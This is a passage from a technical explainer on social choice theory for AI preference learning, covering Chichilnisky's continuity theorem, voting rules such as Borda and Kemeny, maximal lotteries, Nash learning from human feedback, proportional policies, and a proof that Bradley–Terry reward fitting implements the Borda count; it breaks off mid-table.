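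Drawing lots treats all evaluators equally and all options equally, but the ballots no longer determine the winner. The rule's output is instead a lottery that gives A and B a probability of one half each and C a probability of zero. This lottery satisfies anonymity, neutrality and unanimity together. Voting rules called maximal lotteries extend the idea to majority cycles. Both sides have an equal chance of winning, but that may not satisfy the losing side if the same system makes thousands of decisions from one draw.

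Another option is to collect more data. Feys discusses the 2010 Wimbledon match that ended 70–68 in the final set, after which the organizers capped the set at 12–12 and added a short playoff. He thinks this only moved the arbitrariness elsewhere. That seems too harsh, because a playoff provides more evidence of who is playing better. Similarly, a fifth annotator's label is useful evidence if the first four were noisy observers of the same quality, but if the four had different values, the result depends on who happens to be the fifth annotator.

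A reward model can leave A and B tied by setting $r(A) = r(B) > r(C)$, which satisfies all three axioms. The tie becomes a problem again when the system has to answer, and a language model that samples its responses can break it at random.

### Continuity

Weights and scores can change by tiny amounts, so a designer can require *continuity*, which makes little sense for a list of names. Continuity means that a small enough change in the judgments changes the output as little as one likes. This is appealing when annotators score the same item differently on different days. The mathematician and economist Graciela Chichilnisky found in *Social choice and the topology of spaces of preferences* (1980) that continuity conflicts with anonymity and a very weak form of unanimity.

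Let $P$ be the space of possible preferences. *Topological Aggregation of Preferences The Case of a Continuum of Agents* (1994) defines a Chichilnisky rule as a continuous map $\Phi: P^n \to P$ that is anonymous and satisfies

$$\Phi(x, x, \dots, x) = x.$$

This version of unanimity applies only when all evaluators have identical rankings, so it requires nothing when they agree only on a single pair. Chichilnisky's theorem rules out such a rule for two or more evaluators if $P$ contains all smooth preferences over a space of options with at least two dimensions. The theorem doesn't require neutrality, so it still applies when a designer is willing to break ties by convention.

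Linear rewards with two features, length and bluntness, illustrate why. An evaluator's ranking of responses depends only on the direction of the weight vector, because doubling both weights leaves the ranking unchanged. The possible directions form a circle, on which 0° means "longer", 90° "blunter", 180° "shorter" and 270° "gentler".

The natural compromise between two directions is the midpoint of the shorter arc between them. For evaluators at 10° and 50°, it is 30°. But if one evaluator is at 0° and the other moves from 179° to 181°, the midpoint jumps from 89.5° to 270.5°, so a two-degree change turns a preference for blunt answers into a preference for gentle ones. At exactly 180° there are two midpoints and no basis for choosing between them.

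A cleverer formula can't remove the jump. Suppose some rule for two evaluators on the circle meets all three conditions.

1. Hold evaluator 2 at 0° and turn evaluator 1 once around the circle. The output moves continuously and ends where it started, so it has gone around a whole number of times. Call this number $p$. (It may be zero or negative.)
2. By anonymity, turning evaluator 2 while evaluator 1 stays at 0° also takes the output around $p$ times.
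3. Turn evaluator 1 once and then evaluator 2 once. The output goes around $2p$ times in total. Now let evaluator 2 start a little earlier, and then earlier still, until both turn together. The number of circuits is always whole, and under continuity it can't jump from one whole number to another. So it is still $2p$ when both turn together.
4. When both turn together they always agree, and by unanimity the output is the direction they share. It therefore goes around exactly once, which gives $2p = 1$. No whole number satisfies this.

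With $n$ evaluators the equation becomes $np = 1$, which is also impossible. Without anonymity the two evaluators can have different numbers, $p$ and $q$, and only $p + q = 1$ has to hold. Copying evaluator 1 gives $p = 1$ and $q = 0$. Chichilnisky later proved that continuous rules on directions that satisfy the Pareto principle and a further condition can be continuously deformed into a dictatorship. A rule that can be deformed this way may still give more than one evaluator influence. For example, a rule that follows evaluator 1 but leans slightly toward evaluator 2 also deforms into a dictatorship.

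### Why averaging works for scores

If evaluators submit score vectors $x_1, \dots, x_n$, the rule

$$\Phi(x_1, \dots, x_n) = \frac{x_1 + \dots + x_n}{n}$$

is continuous, anonymous and unanimous. It works because the average of score vectors is always another score vector. The average of two opposite directions is the zero vector, which has no direction. As a score vector, zero simply means that every option is equally good. Chichilnisky traces part of the paradox to this difference, since voting records which option people prefer and discards how strongly they prefer it.

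Averaging moves the jump to a later stage, when the system chooses a response. If the two directions are treated as weight vectors of length 1, the averaged weight on bluntness goes from about +0.009 to about −0.009 when the second evaluator moves from 179° to 181°. The scores barely change, but a system that picks the highest-scoring response switches from the bluntest one available to the gentlest, so a continuous reward model doesn't guarantee continuous behavior.

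Geoffrey Heal and Chichilnisky identified in 1983 which spaces of preferences allow such a rule. A space is *contractible* if you can shrink it continuously to a single point without leaving it. A disc is contractible, but a circle isn't, because it has a hole in the middle. *On the homotopy type of choice spaces* (2018) states the result for finite CW complexes, spaces glued together from finitely many simple pieces such as points, segments and discs. On such a space, rules exist for every number of evaluators if and only if the space is contractible. Weinberger (2002), in *On the Topological Social Choice Problem*, strengthened one direction by showing that a connected finite CW complex must be contractible if it has a rule for even one fixed number of evaluators above one. He also found that some non-contractible spaces have such rules once the finiteness condition is dropped.

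Allowing more complicated preferences doesn't remove the hole. *Topological Complexity of Manifolds of Preferences* (1986) shows that the space of all regular preferences has a sphere as a *retract*: the sphere lies inside the larger space, and a continuous map sends the whole space onto the sphere while keeping every point of the sphere fixed. If the larger space had a suitable rule, applying it to preferences on the sphere and mapping the result back would give a suitable rule for the sphere. The sphere can't have one, for the same reason as the circle, so the larger space can't either.

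Restricting the permitted preferences can make a single output possible. *Intersecting families of sets and the topology of cones in economics* calls contractibility a "limit on social diversity" because all the permitted preferences can then be deformed into one. *Social choice and the closed convergence topology* proves that several restricted spaces are contractible, including one of smooth preferences with a single best point inside the space of options, a condition that resembles single-peakedness. If each evaluator has an ideal length and bluntness, and only those ideal points matter, they are easy to average. But the preferences of evaluators who always want more of something can point in opposite directions.

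But even when the space of preferences is contractible, a rule can satisfy all three conditions and still contradict a preference that every evaluator shares. Suppose no evaluator's direction lies strictly between 300° and 360°, which leaves a contractible arc. Averaging the angles as ordinary numbers then satisfies all three conditions. For evaluators at 0° and 300°, it gives 150°. Both evaluators like longer answers, since 300° combines "gentler" with some "longer", but 150° favors shorter ones. The rule therefore meets Chichilnisky's version of unanimity but violates the pairwise version that the rest of the theory relies on.

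### Is continuity worth requiring?

Whether a rule is continuous depends on which changes in preference count as small, and this is partly a choice. Baigent, Huang, Le Breton and Uriarte published comments on Chichilnisky's theorem in the 1980s and 1990. *Social choice and the closed convergence topology* responds to them by replacing the original definition of closeness between preferences with another.

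The condition seems to have no content for a finite list of options, because there are no arbitrarily small changes between rankings. *A Topological Condition for Aggregation on Weak Preference Domains* (2026) replaces it with *face-monotonicity*, which requires that if evaluators turn some strict preferences into ties, the output may change only by turning strict preferences into ties in the same way. A rule that also satisfies anonymity and unanimity can again exist only if every connected part of the preference space is contractible.

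With three options, the six strict rankings form a ring in which neighbors differ by one swap, and between any two neighbors lies the ranking in which the swapped options tie. The ring has a hole, so no rule on it meets all three conditions. Permitting complete indifference fills the hole, just as the zero vector does for directions. Call a set of options that an evaluator ranks above all the rest a division. A rule can then meet the conditions by keeping only the divisions that all evaluators share. For A, B, C and B, A, C, it returns A and B tied above C, which is the fair answer to the problem with two evaluators. But when three evaluators submit A, B, C and two submit B, C, A, they share no division, so the rule returns a complete tie even though all five prefer B to C.

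A more basic objection is that the jump may hardly matter to the evaluators. In the example on the circle, the output jumps from "blunter" to "gentler", but one evaluator wants longer answers, the other wants shorter ones, and neither cares much about bluntness. Moving a response one unit in either output direction changes each evaluator's reward by less than 0.03, compared with 1 for a unit in their favorite direction. Rules tend to jump when the evaluators' preferences nearly cancel out, and in those cases the possible outputs are often about equally good for the group. Majority rule also jumps when one vote changes sides, and few people consider this a flaw.

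The case for continuity is stronger when the result affects people outside the panel. Users of a chatbot would notice if its manner reversed between two versions because one annotator's judgment had shifted slightly. Even then, the designer can randomize instead of looking for a compromise direction. Under *random dictatorship*, the designer follows each evaluator's direction with probability $1/n$. The resulting lottery shifts only slightly when one evaluator's judgment does, treats all evaluators alike, and returns any direction they all share. The rule is also unusually resistant to misreporting.

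## Which voting rules satisfy both axioms, and how do they differ?

Many voting rules satisfy both anonymity and unanimity. Four of the best known can each give a different result from the same ballots, so choosing between them requires further axioms.

### Four rules on one profile

- *Plurality* counts how many evaluators rank an option first.
- A *scoring rule* fixes a list of scores $s_1 \ge s_2 \ge \dots \ge s_m$ and gives an option $s_k$ points for each evaluator who ranks it $k$th. Plurality uses $(1, 0, \dots, 0)$ and Borda uses $(m-1, m-2, \dots, 0)$.
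- *Copeland's rule* counts how many other options an option beats by majority.
- *Kemeny's rule* returns the ranking that contradicts the fewest pairwise judgments. This is the most likely true ranking under Condorcet's model of error.

Suppose 25 evaluators rank three options:

| Ranking | A, B, C | A, C, B | B, C, A | C, A, B | C, B, A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | 6 | 3 | 8 | 4 | 4 |

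The majorities form a cycle. A beats B 13–12, B beats C 14–11, and C beats A 16–9.

| Rule | A | B | C | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality: first choices | 9 | 8 | 8 | A |
| Borda: score | 22 | 26 | 27 | C |
| Copeland: majority wins | 1 | 1 | 1 | Three-way tie |
| Kemeny: fewest judgments contradicted with this option on top | 39 | 33 | 35 | B |

Copeland ignores the size of each victory, so it ties the three options, which have one win each. Kemeny overrides the narrowest victory, A's 13–12 win over B, and ranks the options B, C, A. Borda picks C because of its large win over A. With scores $(1, t, 0)$, the totals are $9 + 4t$ for A, $8 + 10t$ for B and $8 + 11t$ for C. A wins if $t$ is below 1/7 and C wins if it is above, so no scoring rule of this form picks B, the Kemeny winner.

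All four rules are anonymous, but plurality violates unanimity when it is used to produce a ranking. If everyone ranks A, B, C, then B and C tie with zero first choices, although everyone prefers B to C. A scoring rule avoids such ties in every profile only if each position scores strictly higher than the next. Plurality is safer when it is used only to pick a winner, because an option that everyone ranks below another gets no first choices.

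Copeland and Kemeny also satisfy unanimity for rankings. If everyone prefers $a$ to $b$, then $a$ beats $b$ and every option that $b$ beats, so its Copeland score is higher. A Kemeny ranking also can't put $b$ above $a$, because swapping the two would always reduce the number of contradicted judgments.

### Merging two groups

A *Condorcet winner* is an option that beats every other option by majority. A rule is *Condorcet-consistent* if it selects the Condorcet winner whenever there is one. Copeland and Kemeny have this property, but Borda doesn't, as the opening example with five evaluators showed.

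*Reinforcement* requires that if two groups use the same rule and some options win in both, exactly those options win when the groups merge. A developer who collects labels in two countries and gets the same single winner in each would probably expect the same winner from the pooled data. Scoring rules satisfy reinforcement because an option's score in the merged group is the sum of its scores in the two groups.

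No anonymous and neutral rule can have both properties. Consider nine evaluators in two groups:

| Group | Ballots | A against B | A against C | B against C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six evaluators | Two each of A, B, C; B, C, A; C, A, B | 4–2 | 2–4 | 4–2 |
| Three evaluators | Two A, C, B; one C, A, B | 3–0 | 2–1 | 0–3 |
| All nine | | 7–2 | 4–5 | 4–5 |

The group of six is a balanced cycle, so an anonymous and neutral rule must produce a three-way tie. The group of three has a Condorcet winner, A. Since A is the only option that wins in both groups, reinforcement requires A to win among all nine. But C beats both A and B by 5–4 in the merged group, so Condorcet consistency requires C to win.

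Borda chooses A, with 11 points to C's 10. One defense of this choice is that the six evaluators cancel each other out, so the other three should decide. A supporter of Condorcet would reply that the six don't cancel out between A and C, because four of them prefer C. Neither side seems to be making a mistake. They disagree about whether a balanced cycle contains information about the separate pairs in it.

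For three options, this conflict first arises with nine evaluators if reinforcement only requires that shared winners remain among the winners, according to Brandl and Brandt's *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited* (2026). *Condorcet-Consistent Choice Among Three Candidates* (2024) reports that five are enough under the full reinforcement condition.

### Young's theorem and Kemeny's rule

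Peyton Young proved in 1975 that reinforcement almost defines scoring rules. His theorem covers rules that return a set of winners for any number of evaluators, however large. **Such a rule is a scoring rule if and only if it satisfies anonymity, neutrality, reinforcement and continuity.**

Continuity here means that a fixed small group can't overrule a large enough one, though it may break the larger group's ties. This is unrelated to Chichilnisky's continuity condition on spaces of preferences. A rule that picks the plurality winner and breaks ties by Borda score violates it. Suppose A and B tie for the most first choices and A has the higher Borda score. A wins, even if the group is copied a million times. But adding one evaluator who ranks B first makes B the winner, regardless of the number of copies. Without continuity, Young's theorem also admits composite rules like this one, in which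 one scoring rule breaks another's ties.

Young's theorem doesn't require unanimity or scores that decrease from first place to last. It therefore includes a rule that gives the most points for last place, and one that gives every place the same score and always declares a tie. Requiring unanimity for the ranking by total score leaves only the rules with strictly decreasing scores, which include Borda and infinitely many others.

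A designer could choose among scoring rules by estimating how much evaluators value each place. *Optimal Voting* (2026) uses Young's theorem to prove that, under certain assumptions about voters' utilities, a scoring rule maximizes expected social welfare. In the simplest case, evaluators' utilities are independent draws from the same distribution, which is symmetric across options, and the welfare-maximizing score for $k$th place is the average utility of a $k$th-ranked option.

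Kemeny's rule avoids the conflict between Condorcet consistency and reinforcement because it returns rankings. For such rules, reinforcement applies only when the two groups share a whole winning ranking. In the example, the six evaluators have three tied Kemeny rankings (A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B), while the three evaluators have only A, C, B. The groups share a possible winner, A, but no ranking, so reinforcement does not apply, and Kemeny's rule can return C, A, B for all nine.

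Young and Arthur Levenglick proved in 1978 that Kemeny is the only neutral rule of this kind that satisfies both reinforcement and a version of Condorcet consistency for rankings. *Rank Aggregation Using Scoring Rules* (2022) gives a later theorem by Young that Kemeny is the only rule satisfying anonymity, neutrality, unanimity, reinforcement, and independence at the top and at the bottom. The last two conditions mean that removing the first- or last-placed option doesn't change the order of the others. Borda violates independence at the bottom in the profile with 25 evaluators. It ranks C, B, A, but if A is removed, B beats C 14–11.

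### When voting backfires

Participation, under which voting never hurts the voter, also conflicts with Condorcet consistency. Copeland violates it with as few as five evaluators. Suppose four have voted:

| Ranking | B, A, C | C, B, A | A, C, B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | 2 | 1 | 1 |

B beats A 3–1 and ties with C, while A beats C 3–1. Counting a tie as half a win, B has the highest Copeland score and wins. Now a fifth evaluator ranks the options C, B, A. This breaks the tie between B and C in C's favor and creates a majority cycle, so all three options have one win. If the rule breaks ties alphabetically, the winner is A, the fifth evaluator's last choice, whereas B would have won if they had not voted.

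With three options, a better-designed Condorcet-consistent rule can avoid this. Hervé Moulin proved that no such rule can when there are at least four options and at least 25 evaluators. In *Optimal Bounds for the No-Show Paradox via SAT Solving*, Brandt, Geist and Peters (2016) lowered the number of evaluators to 12 using a program that searches for solutions to logical constraints. They also used the program to construct a rule that satisfies both axioms for up to 11 evaluators, so 12 is the exact threshold. Datasets usually have more than 12 evaluators in total, though fewer than 12 usually judge any single comparison.

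Scoring rules satisfy participation if they break ties by a fixed order. A new ballot can move one option past another only if it gives that option more points, which happens only when the evaluator ranks that option higher.

### Duplicated options

Two options are *clones* if every evaluator ranks them next to each other, so that each evaluator places both above or both below any other option. A rule is *cloning-consistent* if adding a clone doesn't affect the other options' chances of winning. In the opening example, B and C are clones, and B wins under Borda only because C, a slightly worse version of B, is on the ballot.

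Under plurality, clones hurt each other instead. If A beats B 4–3 and a copy of A takes two of its four votes, B wins. Adding a slightly worse copy of B also breaks Copeland's three-way tie in the profile with 25 evaluators, because A and B then have two wins each and C has one. Kemeny is less sensitive to clones, but adding three copies of A, which it ranks last in that profile, moves first place from B to C. Ranking B first now contradicts four narrow wins over B instead of one. Sensitivity to clones matters for language models because they can produce many near-identical responses to a prompt.

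| Rule | Unanimity | Condorcet consistency | Reinforcement | Participation | Cloning consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | For winners only | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Borda | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Copeland | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Kemeny | Yes | Yes | For rankings only | No | No |

### Maximal lotteries

Some of these conflicts disappear if the output can be a lottery. Let $M(a,b)$ be the number of evaluators who prefer $a$ to $b$ minus the number who prefer $b$ to $a$. Imagine a game in which two players each secretly name an option. If the first names $a$ and the second names $b$, the second pays the first $M(a,b)$ dollars (or receives money if $M(a,b)$ is negative). A *maximal lottery* is an equilibrium strategy for this game, a lottery $p$ that doesn't lose on average against any other lottery $q$:

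$$\sum_{a, b} p(a)\, M(a,b)\, q(b) \ge 0 \quad \text{for every } q.$$

John von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that one exists. If the number of evaluators is odd and nobody submits ties, there is exactly one.

In the majority cycle with three evaluators, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by a margin of 1. Checking $p$ against each single option is enough.

1. Against A, $p$ gains when it draws C and loses when it draws B, so $p(C) \ge p(B)$.
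2. Against B, it gains with A and loses with C, so $p(A) \ge p(C)$.
3. Against C, it gains with B and loses with A, so $p(B) \ge p(A)$.

All three can hold only if the probabilities are equal, so each option gets one third. The game is rock-paper-scissors.

Among the 25 evaluators, A beats B by 1, B beats C by 3 and C beats A by 7. In such a cycle, each option's probability is proportional to the margin between the *other two*, so A gets 3/11, B gets 7/11 and C gets 1/11. C gets the lowest probability even though it is the Borda winner and has the largest victory.

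This also means that gaining support can hurt an option. If one evaluator changes their ranking from C, B, A to C, A, B, A's margin over B rises from 1 to 3, and the probabilities become 3/13, 7/13 and 3/13. A's chance falls from 27% to 23% because one evaluator ranked it higher. The rule therefore violates *monotonicity*, which requires that moving an option up a ranking never lower its probability. I think this is the most serious objection to the rule.

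In return, maximal lotteries combine properties that no rule without randomization can. Brandl, Brandt and Seedig (2015), in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice*, studied two conditions:

- *Population-consistency*: if two groups both accept the same lottery, the merged group accepts it too.
- *Composition-consistency*: adding clones leaves the other options' probabilities unchanged, and clones divide their joint probability as the rule would if they were the only options.

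For example, suppose a rule gives A and B probability 1/2 each, and then B′, a clone of B, is added. If the rule would choose between B and B′ with probabilities 2/3 and 1/3, composition-consistency gives A, B and B′ probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Brandl and colleagues proved that, under some background assumptions, no rule that returns only sets of tied winners satisfies both conditions, and **maximal lotteries are the only probabilistic rule that does.** Maximal lotteries are also Condorcet-consistent, which means they give a Condorcet winner probability 1.

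The example with nine evaluators shows how this is possible. The group of six gives each option a probability of one third, while the group of three chooses A with certainty. The groups don't accept the same lottery, so population-consistency doesn't apply, and the merged group can choose C.

The original theorem describes an electorate only by the share of evaluators who hold each ranking. Brandl and Brandt extended it to electorates with a finite number of evaluators. The uniqueness result still requires an unlimited supply of possible options. With a fixed list of four or more options, other rules also meet both conditions. The proof needs only a weak form of unanimity: when there is just one evaluator, who prefers A to B, the rule must not choose B for certain. Full unanimity then follows because maximal lotteries give no probability to an option that everyone ranks below another. Without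 the weak condition, a rule that first reverses every ballot would also qualify.

Whether people would accept a lottery depends partly on how often it randomizes. Maximal lotteries randomize only when there is no Condorcet winner. Brandl and colleagues cite simulations with 15 voters in which a Condorcet winner existed 98% of the time with three options but only 59% of the time with 50 options. They think lotteries are better suited to frequent, low-stakes decisions, such as choosing the next song on an internet radio station, than to presidential elections. A language model already samples its responses, so a lottery would not introduce randomness, though a user who asks once gets only one draw.

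### Nash learning from human feedback

A reward model can't represent a majority cycle, so *Nash learning from human feedback* (NLHF) trains a language model without using reward scores. The developer first fits a preference model, which predicts the probability $P(y \succ y')$ that a random evaluator prefers response $y$ to $y'$. The language model's *policy* $\pi$, its probability distribution over responses, then plays against a rival policy:

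$$\max_{\pi} \min_{\pi'} \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi,\, y' \sim \pi'}\big[P(y \succ y')\big].$$

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* proves that the solution is a maximal lottery. With $n$ evaluators and no ties, $P(y \succ y') = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{M(y,y')}{2n}$. The payoffs in the two games differ only by a constant and a positive scale factor, so the games have the same equilibria. In the opening example, this objective selects A with certainty, whereas standard reward-model training favors B.

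The identity holds for the ideal objective, but actual training only approximates the equilibrium. The preference model must also estimate how evaluators would judge most pairs of responses, since they have compared only a few. The axioms apply to the true majority margins and guarantee nothing about errors in these estimates.

### Proportional policies

If 51% of evaluators prefer A and 49% prefer B, Borda and maximal lotteries both choose A every time. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, object that this ignores almost half the population, and that a shift of two percentage points would make both rules choose B every time. They want the probability of choosing an option to reflect the share of evaluators who rank it first.

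Random dictatorship does this exactly, but it can't be computed from pairwise data alone. Suppose one evaluator ranks A, B, C and another ranks C, B, A, so every pair is tied 1–1. If they instead rank B, A, C and C, A, B, every pair is still tied 1–1, but the first choices are now B and C instead of A and C.

The data do set an upper limit. Anyone whose favorite is $y_i$ will choose it in every comparison, so the share of such evaluators can't exceed the share that $y_i$ gets in its worst comparison. Kim and colleagues call this limit $u_i$ and make each option's probability proportional to it:

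$$u_i = \min_{y \neq y_i} P(y_i \succ y), \qquad \pi(y_i) = \frac{u_i}{\sum_j u_j}.$$

In the opening example, the limits are 3/5 for A, 2/5 for B and 0 for C. They add up to 1, so the policy matches the first choices exactly. For the 25 evaluators, the limits are 9/25, 12/25 and 11/25, and the policy gives A 28%, B 37.5% and C 34%. The true first-choice shares are 36%, 32% and 32%, so the formula underrepresents A.

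Kim and colleagues compare their policy with three others on four axioms. *Proportionality* requires every option that someone ranks first to get at least some fraction of its proportional share. *Bounded manipulation* limits how much a group can raise its favorite option's probability by misreporting its preferences, and the limit depends on the group's size.

| Policy | Monotonicity | Unanimity | Proportionality | Bounded manipulation | Computable from pairwise data |
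|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest Borda score | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Maximal lottery | No | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Random dictatorship | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Kim and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Their weak version of unanimity requires only that $a$ be at least as probable as $b$ when everyone prefers $a$ to $b$. However, their formula also passes the strict test, because an option that everyone ranks below some other option has $u_i = 0$.

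With $M$ options, no method based on pairwise data can guarantee every group more than a fraction $2/M$ of its proportional share in all profiles, which is a fifth when there are ten options. Proportionality rules out Condorcet consistency, since giving a Condorcet winner probability 1 leaves no probability for other people's favorites.

Kim and colleagues found that making a policy proportional lowered its win rate. Using 1,297 people's rankings of 20 movies, they measured how often each policy's choice would beat a random movie. Reward-based training scored 78% and Nash learning 77%, but both gave some groups' favorites zero probability. The proportional policy gave every favorite at least 49% of its share but scored only 60%. An adjustable parameter moves the policy gradually between these extremes. Results for a small language model were less clear when GPT-4.1 had to classify which group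 each response would please, because the classification added noise.

A proportional policy makes sense for matters of taste, such as colors or movies. It is harder to justify for medical questions, because if a tenth of evaluators favor a wrong answer, a tenth of users would receive it.

### Choosing between AI models

Maximal lotteries can also rank or select AI systems. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) recommended them for this purpose partly because of their consistency properties. Public leaderboards such as LMArena, where users compare answers from two models, usually fit a Bradley–Terry score to each model instead. With these scores, a company can change other models' positions by submitting several near-copies of its own model.

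Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, found a different weakness. A small change in the mix of voters can greatly change the result. In their example, English-speaking users prefer model 1 to models 2 and 3, and model 2 to model 3, each by 80% to 20%. Spanish-speaking users agree except that they prefer model 3 to model 1 by the same margin, which creates a cycle. If English speakers cast 51% of the pooled votes, model 1 is the Condorcet winner and gets probability 1. If they cast 49%, models 1 and 3 get about 49.5% each. A leaderboard's mix of users can easily change by that much from month to month.

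Their alternative, a *robust lottery*, maximizes the worst result over a range of possible population mixes. On LMArena votes grouped by prompt language, the ordinary maximal lottery put all its probability on Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025. When the range included every possible mix, the robust lottery spread its probability over four models. On votes held back for testing, robust lotteries improved the win rate for the worst-served language groups and slightly reduced it for the best-served. Khalaf and colleagues found the same pattern in the HUMAINE dataset, which they grouped by annotators' ethnicity.

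The repair does not satisfy population-consistency when there are three or more options. It also preserves anonymity only within groups, as pollsters' weights do, and whoever defines the groups decides whose worst case counts.

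## Which voting rule does reward-model training apply?

Minimizing a reward model's loss amounts to applying a voting rule, though the developer doesn't choose one. Under idealized conditions, that rule is the Borda count. The short proof also shows which rule applies when a condition fails.

### The Borda theorem

Fix a prompt and a finite set of responses. Let $P(a \succ b)$ be the share of evaluators who prefer $a$ to $b$, and suppose nobody is indifferent. If every pair appears equally often in the data, the Bradley–Terry loss is proportional to

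$$L(r) = -\sum_{a \neq b} P(a \succ b)\, \log \sigma\big(r(a) - r(b)\big).$$

1. Changing $r(a)$ affects only the comparisons that involve $a$. The slope of the loss is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial r(a)} = \sum_{b \neq a} \Big[\sigma\big(r(a) - r(b)\big) - P(a \succ b)\Big].$$

2. At the minimum every slope is zero, so

$$\sum_{b \neq a} P(a \succ b) = \sum_{b \neq a} \sigma\big(r(a) - r(b)\big).$$

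The left side is $a$'s Borda score divided by the number of evaluators. The fitted model therefore predicts each response's total wins correctly, although it may get the individual pairs wrong.

3. Add $\sigma(0) = 1/2$ to both sides, as if $a$ also faced itself. The right side becomes $g(r(a))$, where $g(t) = \sum_b \sigma(t - r(b))$ now sums over all responses. This function is the same whichever response we started with.
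4. Every term of $g$ rises with $t$, so $g$ is strictly increasing. A response therefore has a higher reward than another exactly when it has a higher Borda score.

Halpern and colleagues trace the equation in step 2 to Ernst Zermelo and say that Bradley and Terry later rediscovered it. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, extended the result to *hidden context*, meaning anything that affects a label but isn't an input to the reward model. Examples include the evaluator's identity, their mood and the criterion they were told to apply. The theorem therefore doesn't require evaluators to be consistent. If someone picks $a$ over $b$ on seven days out of ten, $P(a \succ b)$ includes that variation too.

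The proof relies on four conditions:

- *Free rewards*: the model can give each response any reward, whatever it gives the others. (Real reward models compute rewards from shared parameters, which can break even unanimity.)
- *Known frequencies*: the data give the true share $P(a \succ b)$ for every pair.
- *One distribution of comparisons*: every response faces rivals drawn from the same distribution. If that distribution isn't uniform, the Borda score weights each rival by how often it is drawn.
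- *A finite minimum*: some finite set of rewards minimizes the loss.

The last condition can fail in ordinary data. If a response never loses a comparison, raising its reward always lowers the loss, so no finite reward is best. *Axioms for Learning from Pairwise Comparisons* (Noothigattu, Peters and Procaccia, 2020) shows that if comparisons link all the responses, a finite fit exists exactly when a chain of wins leads from each response to every other. Developers can avoid the problem by adding a small penalty on large rewards, $\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_a r(a)^2$. This adds $\lambda r(a)$ to the slope in step 1, and since $g(t) + \lambda t$ is still increasing, the rewards still follow the Borda order.

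Siththaranjan and colleagues checked the theorem on simulated data in which the options were numbers between 0 and 1. An option below 0.8 was worth its own value to everyone, while an option $a$ above 0.8 was worth either $2a$ or nothing, with equal probability. The average value therefore rises smoothly through 0.8, but an option just below 0.8 beats a random option about 90% of the time, and one just above it only about 45% of the time. The fitted rewards closely followed the Borda scores rather than the averages.

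They also trained reward models on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons and tested them on *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A model trained only on helpfulness labels preferred the harmful answer to the safe one 52.4% of the time, compared with 3.7% for one trained only on harmlessness labels and 25.1% for one trained on both. Borda might produce an intermediate rate like this with the two criteria as voters, but so would almost any other compromise between them.

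### Fitted rewards for the five evaluators

In the opening example, three evaluators rank A, B, C and two rank B, C, A. A finite fit exists because all the evaluators prefer B to C, some prefer C to A, and some prefer A to B. With C's reward set to 0, the fitted rewards are about 1.55 for B and 1.24 for A.

| Pair | Evaluators who prefer the first | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| B against A | 40% | 58% |
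| B against C | 100% | 82% |
| A against C | 60% | 78% |

The model predicts that 58% of evaluators will prefer B to A, although only 40% do. It can't match all three shares at once. It underestimates B's share against C by 18 points, and because B's predicted total must equal its actual total, it overestimates B's share against A by the same amount.

Anonymity holds under the four conditions because only the shares enter the loss. Unanimity also holds. If everyone prefers $a$ to $b$, then anyone who prefers $b$ to some third response also prefers $a$ to it, so $a$ gets at least as many votes as $b$ against every other response, and all the votes against $b$.

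The learned reward violates *majority consistency*, which requires an option to win if more than half of the evaluators rank it first. Three of the five evaluators rank A first, but B gets the highest reward. The learned reward also violates *pairwise majority consistency*, which requires that if the majority preferences over all pairs form a ranking, the output is that ranking. Here, that ranking is A, B, C.

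Further training can magnify the gap between A and B. Developers usually reward the language model for high scores and penalize it for straying from its original behavior $\pi_{\text{base}}$. In the ideal case, Halpern and colleagues explain, the result is

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y)\, e^{\beta r(y)},$$

where a larger $\beta$ means a weaker penalty. Training therefore multiplies the odds of B over A by $e^{0.305\beta}$, which is 1.4 for $\beta = 1$ and 21 for $\beta = 10$. A Borda lead of 7 to 6 can turn into near-certainty, even though a majority prefers the other response.

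### Uneven comparisons

If some pairs appear more often than others, the proof fails at step 2 because the pairs' terms have different weights. As shown earlier, collecting fewer B–C labels can make A tie with B. Uneven data can also violate unanimity, even when every reward is a free parameter.

Suppose two evaluators rank C > A > B > D, one ranks D > C > A > B, and two rank A > B > D > C. All five prefer A to B. Each evaluator labels the pairs A–C, B–D and C–D four times each and A–B once, always in line with their ranking. Nobody labels A–D or B–C.

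| Pair | A–B | A–C | B–D | C–D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | 5–0 | 8–12 | 16–4 | 8–12 |

The fitted reward of B is 0.30 higher than A's. A usually loses to C and C usually loses to D, which makes A look weaker than D, while B beats D easily. The five labels that compare A and B directly are too few to outweigh this indirect evidence. If all six pairs had equal numbers of labels, A would have had the highest Borda score, 11, against 6 for B.

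Noothigattu and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee that holds even for uneven data. Suppose $a$ beats $b$ more often than it loses to $b$ and, against every other option, $a$ has more wins and fewer losses than $b$. Then $a$'s fitted reward is at least as high as $b$'s. If it weren't, swapping the two rewards would fit the data better. The guarantee doesn't apply to the example because A and B face different rivals.

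Their result covers most *random utility models*, which assume that an evaluator compares noisy versions of each option's utility. Examples include the Bradley–Terry model and the Thurstone–Mosteller model, which uses normally distributed noise. They also prove that these models are monotonic in a strong sense, meaning that an annotator's additional label for $a$ over $b$ never lowers $a$'s reward relative to any other option.

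However, these models violate *separability*, which requires that if two datasets each rank $a$ above $b$, their combination does too. For a Bradley–Terry fit with free rewards, the violation needs uneven data, because Borda scores from evenly sampled datasets simply add up. Suppose a developer collects labels in two countries, and only on A–C and B–C:

| | A against C | B against C | Higher reward |
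|---|---|---|---|
| Country 1 | 60–40 | 5–5 | A |
| Country 2 | 9–1 | 80–20 | A |
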